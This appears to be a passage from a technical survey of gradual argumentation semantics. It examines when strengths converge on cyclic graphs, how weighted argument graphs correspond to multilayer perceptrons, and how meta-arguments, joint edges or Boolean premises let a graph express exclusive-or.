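| 1 | 0.448 | 0.451 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.398 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.446 | 0.453 | −0.007 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.396 | 0.108 |
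| Eventually, even updates | 0.641 | 0.272 | 0.369 |
| Eventually, odd updates | 0.315 | 0.591 | −0.276 |

The rule has a fixed point at d ≈ 0.049, with blue at 0.474 and green at 0.425. The updates never reach it because the rule's slope there is about −1.04, which means each update moves d to the other side of the fixed point and increases the error by nearly 4%. The error stops growing only when the logistic curve flattens out, and the graph then alternates between the last two rows of the table. On even updates blue looks accepted and green rejected, and on odd updates the reverse is true.

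Potyka adds that the example still diverges if the weights are 0.67, but a recalculation shows that it converges. The slope at the fixed point is about −0.992, and the rule is nowhere steeper than 0.995, so every update brings d closer to its limit. Convergence is so slow that it is easy to mistake for permanent oscillation. After 100 updates, d still alternates between about 0.07 and 0.03, and it takes about 500 updates to come within 0.001 of the limit. Permanent oscillation begins at a weight of about 0.675.

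In an acyclic graph, strengths always settle, however large the weights. Arguments without incoming edges have their final strength from the start, and those that depend only on them reach theirs after one update. Continuing this way, every argument is final after at most as many updates as there are edges in the longest path. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove this for every two-step semantics that meets their basic conditions. Repeatedly updating all n arguments together can still recompute each one n times. In the 2018 report *Extending Modular Semantics*, Potyka proves that a single pass, evaluating each argument after those it depends on, gives the same strengths in linear time, including the time to find the order.

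### When a graph with cycles must settle

Potyka's 2020 paper also gives a condition under which the MLP-based semantics converges even when the graph has cycles. Let W be the largest edge weight, ignoring signs, and P the largest number of attackers and supporters that any argument has. The strengths settle if W·P is less than 4.

If two sets of strengths for the same graph differ by at most e at any argument, their aggregates differ by at most W·P·e, because each aggregate adds up at most P strengths, each multiplied by at most W. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so after one update the two sets of strengths differ by at most (W·P/4)·e. If W·P is below 4, every update therefore shrinks the distance between any two sets of strengths. The contraction principle then guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that the updates converge to it from any starting values.

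The convergence guarantee depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, but Potyka's proof, as printed, gives the sum of the signed weights. In the six-argument graph, the signed weights into each argument add up to 0, which would wrongly guarantee convergence.

In that graph, each argument has six incoming edges, so weights of 0.7 give a W·P of 4.2. Oscillation begins at a weight of 0.675, where W·P is 4.05, and moving the two base scores closer together brings this W·P threshold arbitrarily close to 4. Potyka is therefore right that the condition can hardly be relaxed without further assumptions about the graph, although the example with weights of 0.67 does not show this.

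The same argument limits the number of updates. Strengths lie between 0 and 1, so the error is at most 1 at the start and at most (W·P/4)ⁿ after n updates. It is below ε once

n > log ε / log(W·P/4).

| W·P | Updates that guarantee an error below 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 3.9 | 273 |
| 3.99 | 2,760 |

This formula's bound on the number of iterations grows without limit as W·P approaches 4. Potyka misreads the formula and says that the number of iterations falls as W and P grow, because large weights move the strengths more quickly.

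If all weights are 1 or −1, the MLP-based semantics is guaranteed to converge when each argument has at most three attackers and supporters in total. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove convergence for up to four under the Euler-based semantics, but for only one under quadratic energy. DF-QuAD also has a guarantee for only one, provided that no base score is exactly 0 or 1. Beyond that limit, DF-QuAD can fail to converge even with two arguments. For example, if their base scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other, the first update changes their strengths to 0.18 and 0.82, and the second to 0.96 and 0.04. In the long run, each argument alternates between almost full acceptance and almost full rejection.

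### Why no sum settles on every graph

Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that, for semantics that add up strengths, no influence function that meets their basic conditions makes the strengths settle on every graph.

Their proof uses the two-colour graph with k arguments of each colour and weights of 1 and −1. The first update always weakens the stronger group and strengthens the weaker one. If this makes their strengths equal or swaps their order, the strengths never settle. The second update moves them at least as far apart as they were at the start, the third makes them meet or cross by at least as much as the first did, and so on. The table above shows this behaviour, with blue at 0.448 and green at 0.451 after one update. At weight 0.67 blue stays just above green, at 0.450 against 0.449, which fits the finding that this version converges.

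For any given influence function, some graph of this kind makes the groups change places. Let the gap between the base scores be 1/k. The weaker group then has an aggregate of k × 1/k = 1, so its strength rises by roughly the same amount whatever k is. The gap shrinks as k grows, so for a large enough k the weaker group overtakes the stronger one, and the strengths oscillate for ever.

Some formulas that add up strengths work on cyclic graphs, but they are designed for graphs without supports. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022) lists several attack-only semantics that work on cyclic graphs. One is the weighted h-categorizer, which divides an argument's base score by 1 plus the sum of its attackers' strengths. Mossakowski and Neuhaus combined this formula with a matching one for supports, and the combination fails to converge even on a graph of two arguments,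 whose strengths alternate between (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5).

### The price of guaranteed convergence

Mossakowski and Neuhaus also found semantics under which strengths settle on every graph. For each argument, these count only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, so the aggregate can't grow with the number of arguments. Any influence function whose slope stays below 1/2 then gives a contraction, and the Euler-based one qualifies because its slope is at most 1/4.

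Potyka's 2018 report shows that this limits how far strengths can move. If the aggregate never exceeds B in size and the influence function is never steeper than λ, no argument's final strength can differ from its base score by more than B·λ. For the strongest-only version of the Euler-based semantics, B is 1 and λ is 1/4, so no set of attackers or supporters can move an argument more than 0.25 from its base score, which violates open-mindedness. For example, an argument with base score 0.9 ends at 0.86 whether it has one attacker of strength 0.9 or a hundred.

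A gentler method is to keep the sum and divide it by a constant κ before applying the influence function. For quadratic energy with κ = 5, the argument's strength falls from 0.9 to 0.87 with one such attacker and to 0.21 with ten, compared with 0.50 and 0.01 without the division. Enough attackers can still defeat the argument, but this κ guarantees convergence only for graphs with at most two attackers and supporters per argument. More connected graphs need a larger κ, which reduces the effect of each attacker and supporter.

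In 2026, Alfano and colleagues proved a similar condition for their drl semantics. It limits γ, the constant that scales the effect of attackers and supporters. Their proof requires a smooth curve, so they replace the sharp cut-offs at 0 and 1 with slightly rounded ones. The strengths then settle if γ is below 2/(3P) in the first variant of their aggregate, or below 1/P in the second, where P is again the largest number of attackers and supporters of any argument.

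These values of γ are small. The aggregate is at most P in absolute value, and drl moves the base score by γ/2 times the aggregate, so under the first variant's condition no strength can move more than 1/3 from its base score. If one argument in a graph has ten attackers, γ must be below 0.067, and a single full-strength attacker anywhere in the graph then lowers its target by at most 0.033. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's example, two arguments alternate at γ = 1 and settle at γ = 2/3, although convergence is guaranteed only below 1/3 or 1/2.

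Alfano and colleagues also state that the smoothed drl settles for every positive γ if each argument lies on at most one cycle, but two arguments that attack each other give a counterexample. If both have base score 0.9 and γ is 3, the first update gives 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.9, which is negative, so both strengths drop to 0. With no attack left, both return to 0.9 at the next update, and the process repeats. The same pair settles at 0.6 when γ is 1, so the theorem needs at least an upper limit on γ.

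Wang and Shen (2026), in *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, get convergence on every graph by giving up the single strength. Each argument has an acceptability, which depends on its base score and supporters, and a rejectability, which depends on its attackers. An attack does not lower the target's acceptability. It raises the target's rejectability, and this weakens the target's effect on other arguments. In the simplest of their three versions, the effect h of an argument is its acceptability divided by 1 plus its rejectability, and

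- acceptability = β + (1 − β) · M / (1 + M), where M is the largest h among the supporters;
- rejectability = N / (1 + N), where N is the largest h among the attackers.

For the claim about AI and jobs, with base score 0.5, supporters at 0.1 and 0.2 and an attacker at 0.9, this gives an acceptability of 0.58 and a rejectability of 0.47. The acceptability exceeds the base score even though the attacker is much stronger than the supporters. Wang and Shen prove that acceptability can never fall below the base score. Their semantics may suit a reader who wants to see both sides of a debate separately. A classifier has to give one answer, so its designer would still need a rule for combining the two numbers, and the convergence proof doesn't show which rule is reasonable.

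### Taking smaller steps

The updates in the six-argument graph fail because they overshoot. One can avoid this without changing the semantics by moving each strength only part of the way towards its updated value:

new strength = old strength + h × (updated strength − old strength).

A step size h of 1 gives the ordinary update. With h = 0.5, the difference between blue and green goes from 0.1 to 0.048 in one step, close to its limit of 0.049. In the two-argument example for DF-QuAD, Potyka found that the oscillation persists at step sizes of 0.9 and 0.8 but dies out at 0.5.

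As h shrinks towards 0, the rule becomes a system of differential equations in which each strength moves towards its updated value at a speed equal to the distance between them. This is the continuous version of a semantics, and the ordinary update is a crude approximation to it. If the continuous strengths settle, they settle at a fixed point of the ordinary update. They agree with the ordinary result on acyclic graphs, and on cyclic ones whenever the contraction argument applies. On the two-colour graph, strengths under the continuous MLP-based semantics settle whatever the weights, because a larger difference between the groups always lowers the difference they are moving towards.

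It was not known in 2018 whether continuous versions converge on all graphs. In *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, Potyka (2018) reported that nobody had found a counterexample and guessed that quadratic energy always converges. The 2020 paper on neural networks still described the general question as open.

For the MLP-based semantics, three arguments are enough to answer it in the negative. Let them attack one another in a ring with weight −10, and give them base scores of 0.99, 0.993 and 0.995. The ring has only one fixed point, with all three strengths near 0.5. Around this point, raising an attacker's strength by a small amount lowers its target's updated value by 2.5 times as much, which is the weight of 10 times the logistic slope of 1/4. If a ring has an odd number n of attacks, each with slope m, small imbalances grow at a rate of up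 to

m · cos(180°/n) − 1.

Here the rate is 2.5 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.25, which is positive, so the strengths move away from their only equilibrium and keep circling around it. With exactly equal base scores, the three would move in step and the circling would not appear. The large weight isn't essential, since ten copies of each argument with weights of −1 have the same effect.

The same formula counts against the guess about quadratic energy. Under quadratic energy, the slope m in such a ring is always below 2, so three groups of arguments cannot produce a positive rate. Potyka's hardest test graphs were loops of three groups, and their oscillations did die out. With five groups, the rate can be positive. If every argument attacks all five members of the next group and the base scores are close to 1 but not all equal, the slope is about 1.39 and the rate is 1.39 × 0.81 − 1, or about 0.13. These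 graphs contain only attacks, and the tutorial's informal argument was that the strengths must converge in that case.

### How often strengths settle in practice

Rings like these are designed to be hard cases, and random graphs are easier. Potyka's Attractor, a Java library that computes strengths with ordinary or continuous updates, comes with a benchmark of 3,000 random graphs, 100 at each of 30 sizes from 100 to 3,000 arguments. In the 2018 experiments on such graphs, with up to tens of thousands of edges, strengths under the continuous quadratic energy semantics usually settled within seconds, and running time grew at most quadratically with graph size.

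Alfano and colleagues ran mqe and drl on the same benchmark with γ = 1, far above the values their theorem covers. With every variant, strengths settled in at least 95% of the 3,000 graphs, which leaves up to 150 graphs per variant without an answer. They also report that running time grew more slowly than the number of arguments, probably because fixed overheads dominated at these sizes. This trend can't continue indefinitely as graphs grow, because each update has to visit every argument.

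Convergence fails more often in assumption-based argumentation, where arguments are derived from assumptions by rules. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) converted synthetic problems of this kind into ordinary argument graphs and found that existing semantics converged in only about 70% of the scenarios. Versions of the paper's own semantics, which scores the assumptions directly, converged in 90%. How often strengths settle therefore depends heavily on where the graphs come from, and a rate measured on random graphs is a poor guide to graphs that people or learning algorithms build.

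For graphs that do not settle, Potyka's tutorial suggests a time limit, for example 30 seconds, after which the program lists the arguments whose strengths are still changing. Sometimes the range of a strength is informative enough, since an argument that swings between 0.8 and 0.9 is fairly strong throughout. In the six-argument graph the range does not help, because both colours keep crossing 0.5.

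### The cost of an answer

On an acyclic graph, the amount of computation needed for evaluation is known in advance. With cycles, one update takes about as much computation as a whole acyclic evaluation, and the total depends on the number of updates. If W·P is 2, each further decimal place of accuracy takes three or four updates. At 3.9, it can take about 91. Above 4 there is no general bound, since the process may never end. In the continuous version, the total is similarly the computation for one update times the number of steps, and one usually repeats the run with a smaller step size to check that the result stays the same.

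Inferring a graph from its strengths can be much harder than computing strengths from a graph. In *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics*, Oren and Yun (2022) asked whether any set of attacks could produce given final strengths from given base scores. This problem is NP-complete for the weighted h-categorizer and for a semantics that prioritises the number of attackers, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. It is easy for a semantics that uses only the strongest attacker. These results are about reconstructing a graph and do not show that computing strengths in a given cyclic graph is hard.

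Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only acyclic graphs. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) does so because strengths may otherwise be undefined, and calls this a common assumption. One can object that this restriction removes what makes argumentation interesting. In Dung's theory an acyclic graph has only one reasonable outcome, while real disputes, like the one about Nixon, often consist of arguments that attack each other. Without cycles, evaluating a debate means working through a list of formulas.

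For a classifier, that is largely an advantage, because it has to give an answer for every case, and the answer should not depend on a step size or a time limit. A learning algorithm also evaluates the graph many times on every training example, so fast, predictable evaluation matters more than it would for a single debate. The restriction limits little in the layered graphs described earlier, where the features of a case are given and there is no reason for the verdict to attack them. The labels do compete, but mutual attacks are unnecessary because softmax compares their strengths after the single pass.

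## Exclusive-or: what argument graphs can express, and their equivalence to neural networks

An exclusive-or is a function that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two features holds. For example, many staircase lights have a switch at each end and are on when exactly one switch is up. Exclusive-or is about the simplest function that an argument graph cannot compute without a middle layer.

Suppose *upstairs* is the argument that the upstairs switch is up, and *downstairs* is the argument that the downstairs switch is up. Each has strength 1 if its switch is up and 0 otherwise. Both point directly to the class argument *light*, the claim that the light is on.

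### Why inputs and a class argument are not enough

Under the MLP-based semantics, each accepted input adds its edge weight to the log-odds of *light*. Write b for the log-odds of the base score of *light*, and u and d for the weights of the edges from *upstairs* and *downstairs*. A strength above 0.5 means positive log-odds, so the graph has to meet four conditions:

| Upstairs | Downstairs | Log-odds of *light* | Required sign |
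|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | b | negative |
| up | down | b + u | positive |
| down | up | b + d | positive |
| up | up | b + u + d | negative |

The log-odds must be negative in both rows where the light is off, so their sum, 2b + u + d, must be negative. The log-odds in the two rows where the light is on have the same sum, but it must be positive because each of them must be positive. No base score and pair of weights can satisfy both conditions.

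Changing the acceptance threshold does not help, because it shifts both sides of the contradiction equally. Adding a second class argument for "the light is off" does not help either, because the classifier then compares two strengths, and the difference between their log-odds is still a constant plus one term per switch. An edge between the two inputs has no effect, since an argument with base score 0 or 1 always keeps that score as its strength under this semantics.

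A graph of this kind with one class argument is a logistic regression. It is the easiest argument graph to read because each input changes the odds of the class by the same factor, whatever the other inputs are. For the same reason, a feature cannot count for the class in one context and against it in another. Of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two binary features, only exclusive-or and its opposite require a feature to do this, so logistic regression can represent the other 14.

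None of the six semantics compared earlier can compute exclusive-or with two inputs and one class argument. Moving the upstairs switch up has to raise the strength of *light* when the downstairs switch is down, and lower it when the downstairs switch is up. But each edge is either a support or an attack, and all six semantics satisfy the reinforcement principle, under which a stronger supporter never lowers its target's strength and a stronger attacker never raises it.

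### Two meta-arguments solve the problem

The graph needs arguments for combinations of switches. *Upstairs* supports the meta-argument *upstairs only* with weight 10, and *downstairs* attacks it with weight −10. For a second meta-argument, *downstairs only*, these weights are swapped. Both meta-arguments support *light* with weight 10. The two meta-arguments and *light* each have a base score of about 0.0067 (log-odds of −5), so each is rejected unless something supports it.

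With only the upstairs switch up, *upstairs only* has log-odds −5 + 10 = 5 and a strength of 0.993. The log-odds of *downstairs only* are −5 − 10 = −15, so its strength is practically 0. *Light* then has log-odds −5 + 10 × 0.993 = 4.93. With both switches up, the attack and the support on each meta-argument cancel, so both meta-arguments stay at their base score.

| Upstairs | Downstairs | *Upstairs only* | *Downstairs only* | *Light* |
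|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| up | down | 0.993 | 0.000 | 0.993 |
| down | up | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| up | up | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

A different pair of meta-arguments can produce the same four verdicts. Both inputs support *at least one*, which has a base score of 0.0067, and *both*, which has a base score so low (log-odds −15) that it is accepted only when both inputs are. *At least one* supports *light*, and *both* attacks it. With weights of ±10, *light* ends at 0.007 or 0.992. This graph has as many arguments and edges as the first and computes nearly the same numbers, but it gives a different explanation of why the light is on.

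### The equivalence with multilayer perceptrons

Both graphs are small neural networks. In a multilayer perceptron with logistic units, each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights of its connections, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies the logistic function φ. The MLP-based semantics does the same, with the log-odds of the base score as the bias. Potyka therefore translates one into the other piece by piece:

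| Multilayer perceptron | Argument graph |
|---|---|
| Unit | Argument |
| Connection with weight w | Edge with weight w, an attack if w is negative and a support if it is positive |
| Bias θ of a unit | Base score β = φ(θ) |
| Feature value at an input unit | Base score of an input argument |
| Output of a unit | Strength of an argument |

In the other direction, a base score β becomes the bias ln(β / (1 − β)). Input arguments have no incoming edges and keep their base scores, so the first layer has the same values in both models. Each later layer applies the same formula to the same numbers, so the outputs are also equal. Every layered acyclic graph under this semantics is therefore a multilayer perceptron with logistic units, and vice versa.

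The equivalence requires feature values between 0 and 1 and logistic units. No argument after the first layer may have a base score of exactly 0 or 1, because that would need an infinite bias. Potyka thinks the approach would work in principle for other activation functions, such as the rectified linear units common in modern networks, but their outputs can exceed 1 and are harder to read as degrees of acceptance.

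Links between the two fields are older than this result. Potyka cites 2005 work by Garcez, Gabbay and Lamb that encoded a kind of argument framework as a neural network. In that framework, each argument promotes a value, and different audiences rank the values differently. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and output) could compute which arguments prevail. Potyka's equivalence also allows the reverse translation, from any trained logistic network to an argument graph.

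The translation gives every weight an intuitive meaning, but Potyka notes that the networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density". For example, a layer of 100 units that takes a 28-by-28-pixel image as input has 78,400 connections, and calling them attacks and supports does not make them easier to follow. Potyka sees more promise in going from graphs to networks. A person could draw a small graph from background knowledge, connect it to a dense network trained for another part of the task, and tune the weights of both together with the usual methods for training networks.

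### What universal approximation gives

The equivalence also lets us apply results about neural networks to argument graphs. By a classic theorem, networks with one hidden layer of logistic units can approximate any continuous function to within any margin of error over a bounded range of inputs. Spieler and colleagues use it to show that argument graphs can do the same with a single layer of meta-arguments, if that layer is large enough.

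The theorem is less impressive for classifiers with binned inputs. The toy census problem described earlier has three features with three categories each, so its classifier can distinguish only 27 kinds of people. A graph can reproduce any assignment of labels by acting as a lookup table, with one meta-argument for each kind of person that is accepted only when all three of its inputs are accepted. With ten features of three categories each, such a graph would have 59,049 meta-arguments. Adding meta-arguments also cannot recover information lost in binning.

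The theorem guarantees that a suitable graph exists, but it gives no useful limit on the graph's size and no method for finding it. It also does not guarantee that the meta-arguments mean anything. The two graphs for the staircase light show that even a perfect fit does not determine the meta-arguments. Both sets of meta-arguments in that example have a simple description, but a training algorithm that uses only the final verdict does not favour such sets over those without a simple description.

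### What a cap on edge weights costs

Potyka's 2020 definition allows any real number as a weight, including the ±10 used here. Spieler and colleagues allow only weights from −1 to 1 in their classifiers. This common scale makes edges easier to compare, but it has a large effect on this example.

Cutting the weights to ±1 without changing the base scores gives *light* a strength of 0.007 in all four cases, so the graph never classifies the light as on. With the best base scores, about 0.20 for the meta-arguments and 0.39 for *light*, the graph classifies all four cases correctly, but only narrowly. The strength of *light* is then 0.511 when exactly one switch is up and 0.489 otherwise. No other weights within the cap give a wider margin with two meta-arguments. The margin is small because the graph relies on the bend in the logistic curve to distinguish a combination from the sum of its parts,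 and a step of 1 on the log-odds scale covers a stretch of the curve that is almost straight.

The meta-arguments also become vague. *Upstairs only* has a strength of 0.40 when its description is true, 0.08 when only the downstairs switch is up, and 0.20 in the other two cases, so it is never more accepted than rejected.

Each additional meta-argument widens the gap between the "on" and "off" cases by at most 0.044 in log-odds. The capped graph would need about 220 meta-arguments to match the confidence of the original. If the designer may also copy the inputs, ten copies of each input and each meta-argument reproduce the original outputs exactly, using 41 arguments and 420 edges instead of 5 arguments and 6 edges.

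The cap therefore does not change which functions the graphs can express, but it can greatly increase the number of arguments needed. It applies to only one side of the formula. Base scores can still have log-odds of any size, so a base score of 0.0067 takes more than five full-strength supporters to overcome. A classifier that only has to name the more likely label would still get all four cases right with strengths of 0.489 and 0.511. For a learning algorithm that rewards confidence, however, this solution is hardly better than guessing, because it reduces the usual measure of error only from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.671. The algorithm may easily miss such a small improvement.

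### The same networks as statements about typical cases

Giordano (2021), in *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back*, reads the same networks as lists of weighted conditionals. A weighted conditional specifies how much a property counts for or against being a typical member of a category. In one example, being a bird adds 100 to a penguin's typicality, being black adds 50, and flying subtracts 70. Reddy is a red bird that flies, and scores 100 − 70 = 30. Opus does not fly, and is a bird and black to degree 0.8 each, so Opus scores 80 + 40 = 120 and is the more typical penguin.

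In a network, this is a connection of weight −70 from a unit for "flies" to a unit for "penguin". As an argument graph, it means flying is a reason against classifying the animal as a penguin. As a conditional, it means penguins typically don't fly. The conditional runs from the category to its features, opposite to the edge, and people may find one direction more natural depending on the subject.

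Giordano treats the bias as the weight of a connection from an input that is always 1, so an argument with incoming edges has no separate base score. The base score of 0.0067 in the staircase graph becomes an attack of weight −5 from an argument whose strength is always 1.

The conditionals also provide a way to test whether a meta-argument's name is accurate. Giordano defines a unit's typical cases as the inputs on which its output is highest, so one can check a statement about typical cases over a set of inputs. For *upstairs only*, the typical case has the upstairs switch up and the downstairs switch down, as the name suggests. But the capped version, which never exceeds 0.40, passes the same test. The test shows only where a meta-argument is strongest, so one still has to check how strong it is there and how weak it is elsewhere.

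### Edges that start from several arguments

One can also allow more complicated edges instead of adding meta-arguments. Yun and Vesic (2021), in *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Bipolar SETAFs*, use an example that goes back to Prakken. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but a person may find the two together less unpleasant than this suggests, because the rain cools the air. Yun and Vesic represent this with separate attacks on *jogging* from *heat* and *rain*, and a joint support from both. If a person finds hot rain especially unpleasant, a joint attack replaces the joint support. Giordano suggests a similar extension, in which edges start from Boolean combinations of arguments.

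Yun and Vesic give the attack from *heat* a weight of 0.8 and the one from *rain* a weight of 0.5. Suppose that the joint support has a weight of 0.2 and *jogging* a base score of 0.5. If *heat* and *rain* have strength 1 whenever they hold, three of the semantics give these strengths for *jogging*:

| Weather | DF-QuAD | Euler-based | MLP-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat only | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
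| Rain only | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Both, without the joint support | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Both, with the joint support | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The joint support helps under every semantics, but only DF-QuAD scores hot and rainy weather as better for jogging than heat alone. DF-QuAD combines the two attacks to 0.9 instead of 1.3, so a small support makes more difference. Under the other two semantics, the joint support would need a weight above 0.5 to have this effect, and above 1.3 to make the combination an overall reason to go jogging. Yun and Vesic allow weights only up to 1.

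A joint edge also solves the staircase light problem without any meta-argument. Each switch supports *light* with weight 10, and the two together attack it with weight −20. With a base score of 0.0067, the log-odds of *light* are 5 when exactly one switch is on and −5 otherwise, as required. The joint edge also separates the two outcomes more clearly under the cap. Supports of 0.5 and a joint attack of −1 give strengths of 0.56 and 0.44, compared with 0.511 and 0.489 for the two meta-arguments, because the joint edge computes "both" exactly while the meta-arguments approximate it with a logistic curve.

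### The force of a set

When the members of a set are only partly accepted, we need a rule for the force of the whole set. Yun and Vesic multiply the strength of the weakest member by the weight of the edge, reasoning that every member is necessary. If *heat* has strength 0.9 and *rain* has 0.3, the joint support is 0.3 times the edge's weight.

Rapberger and colleagues compared this minimum with three alternatives in their work on assumption-based argumentation. Joint attacks arise naturally there, because a rule may need several assumptions to reach its conclusion. They set out six conditions for the force of a set. For instance, a set should be no stronger than its weakest member, and an additional premise should never make it stronger. The minimum and the product of the strengths meet all six conditions, while the sum and the maximum meet only the condition that a set with a single member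 is as strong as that member. Their example has three attacking sets:

| Strengths of the members | Minimum | Product | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under the sum, the attack that relies on two doubtful premises is the strongest. Under both the sum and the maximum, a set of premises still has some force even when it contains a completely rejected premise.

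The choice between the minimum and the product is less clear. In another of their examples, a plan for a picnic has a base score of 1 and faces one joint attack, from the assumptions that bad weather is forecast and that no friends are around. If these have strengths 0.1 and 0.2, the product gives the attack a force of 0.02, and the picnic's final strength under DF-QuAD is 0.98. With the minimum, the force is 0.1 and the final strength is 0.9. If the strengths are probabilities, the product is the chance that both assumptions hold when they are independent, and the minimum is the highest that chance can be. The product therefore suits unrelated premises, and the minimum suits premises that tend to hold together, as when friends stay at home because of the rain.

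The difference grows with the number of premises. Ten premises at 0.9 have a minimum of 0.9 but a product of 0.35. With the minimum, a reader needs to look only at the weakest premise, but strengthening any other premise has no effect. On graphs with cycles, larger sets of premises also weaken the convergence guarantee that Rapberger and colleagues prove for the product, while the guarantee for the minimum does not depend on their size.

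They also show that joint edges can make a graph smaller. In one example with four assumptions and two rules, the graph with joint edges has four nodes and two attacks. The standard translation into an ordinary graph adds a node for each use of a rule, which gives six nodes and three attacks. The added nodes serve as meta-arguments. They may also make cyclic graphs harder to evaluate, since strengths settled less often in the translated graphs.

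### Attacks on attacks

Another way to make one argument's effect depend on another is to let arguments attack edges. In *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex (2026) define the first gradual semantics for such graphs. Arguments and attacks each have an initial weight, can be attacked, and receive a final strength. Every attack starts from a single argument, and there are no supports.

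In one example from Amgoud and colleagues, a classifier predicts which employees will go hiking. One explanation is that Paul will not go because he is not on vacation. Another is that John will go because he has no meeting. These explanations conflict because they imply opposite predictions for an employee who is neither on vacation nor in a meeting. If everyone at the company who is not on vacation has meetings, no such employee exists and the conflict disappears. Amgoud and colleagues represent this fact as an argument that attacks the two attacks between the explanations, rather than the explanations themselves, so both explanations can stand.

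In the jogging example, suppose every argument and attack starts with a strength of 1 and is divided by 1 plus the force of the strongest attack on it. An attack's force is its strength times the strength of the argument it starts from. *Heat* alone lowers *jogging* to 0.5. Now suppose *heat* also attacks the attack from *rain*, and *rain* attacks the attack from *heat*. When both hold, each attack on *jogging* falls to 0.5 and *jogging* ends at 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, so heat and rain together are less of an obstacle than heat alone. If the attacks on *jogging* are added instead, their combined force is 1 and *jogging* ends at 0.5, the same as with heat alone. As with joint edges, the same graph supports different conclusions under different formulas.

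These graphs were not difficult to evaluate. In experiments by Amgoud and colleagues, all the strengths settled in fewer than 20 updates, even for large frameworks. But the graphs may be harder to read than ordinary ones. In an ordinary graph, one can explain an argument's strength from its direct attackers and supporters, whereas here one also has to check whether anything has weakened the edges.

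### Arguments with Boolean operators inside

A single argument can also combine the inputs. In an ordinary argumentative decision graph, each argument has one premise, such as "the customer is a student", and may have a conclusion about the label. *A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks* (Rizzo and Longo, 2023) extends this format to premises joined by AND and OR, and calls the result an xADG. One argument can then express exclusive-or: the light is on because (upstairs is up AND downstairs is down) OR (upstairs is down AND downstairs is up).

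Rizzo and Longo build these graphs from decision trees. Each branch of the tree becomes an argument with one premise, and arguments on different paths may attack each other. The program then merges arguments that have the same conclusion, attackers and targets, joining their premises with OR. It also removes arguments that have no conclusion and serve only to attack others. Each target of such an argument receives the negation of its premise as an additional condition, joined with AND. The graph keeps the predictions of the tree throughout. The table gives rounded averages over 100 runs on four public data sets:

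| Data set | Tree nodes | Arguments | Attacks | Premises per argument | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 27 | 9 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.94 |
| Census income | 27 | 9 | 7 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| Bank marketing | 15 | 7 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| Heart attack complications | 15 | 3 to 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.61 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy over the classes, so guessing between two labels scores 0.5. The smallest graph is therefore also the least informative.

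An earlier method builds graphs with one premise per argument directly from the data. On the census data, its graph had 21 arguments and 78 attacks, while the xADG had about 9 arguments and 7 attacks. The xADG had about 22 premises, almost the same as the earlier method's 21, so nearly all of the reduction is in attacks. Its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. On the car data, both methods produced eight or nine arguments, but the xADG had almost three times as many premises and was more accurate, at 0.94 compared with 0.88. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the Boolean operators, because the two methods also learn in different ways.

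The advantage of an xADG over the decision trees themselves is uncertain. Potyka, Bazo and colleagues (2022) point out that trees quickly become hard to interpret as they branch, and an xADG has fewer parts. But a single path through a tree always gives a complete answer, while a reader of an xADG may have to compare several arguments that attack each other. Rizzo and Longo find that neither form is decisively smaller. They did not test which form people understand better, leaving user studies to future work.

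These graphs also do not use gradual strengths. Each argument is accepted or rejected under a cautious version of Dung's rules, and Rizzo and Longo note that their simplifications may change the result under a semantics in which the number of attackers matters. Under any semantics that adds up strengths, two separate attackers at full strength contribute −2, but only −1 if they are merged into a single argument with OR.

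### Hidden nodes or more complex edges

The staircase light shows what each approach saves:

| Version | Arguments | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Two meta-arguments | 5 | 6 |
| One meta-argument, *both*, plus direct edges from the inputs | 4 | 5 |
| Joint edge | 3 | 3, one of them with two sources |
| xADG, with one argument for each label | 2, with four premises each | 0 |

The function and the amount a reader has to understand are the same in each case. As the number of nodes falls, the remaining parts become more complicated. Yun and Vesic claim only that joint edges represent the jogging example naturally, not that they are necessary for it.

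Meta-arguments have some advantages over joint edges that a node count does not show. Each meta-argument has its own strength, so one can check whether it is accepted in a given case. Other arguments can attack or support it, and it can affect several class arguments at once, whereas a joint edge has to be repeated for every class. However, a joint edge has a clear meaning because its sources fully define it, while a learned meta-argument may have ten incoming edges of different weights and no short description.

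The better choice depends on the function. Suppose a light has ten switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. Ten meta-arguments are enough to represent this, for "at least one switch is up", "at least two are up" and so on. The odd-numbered ones support *light* and the even-numbered ones attack it.

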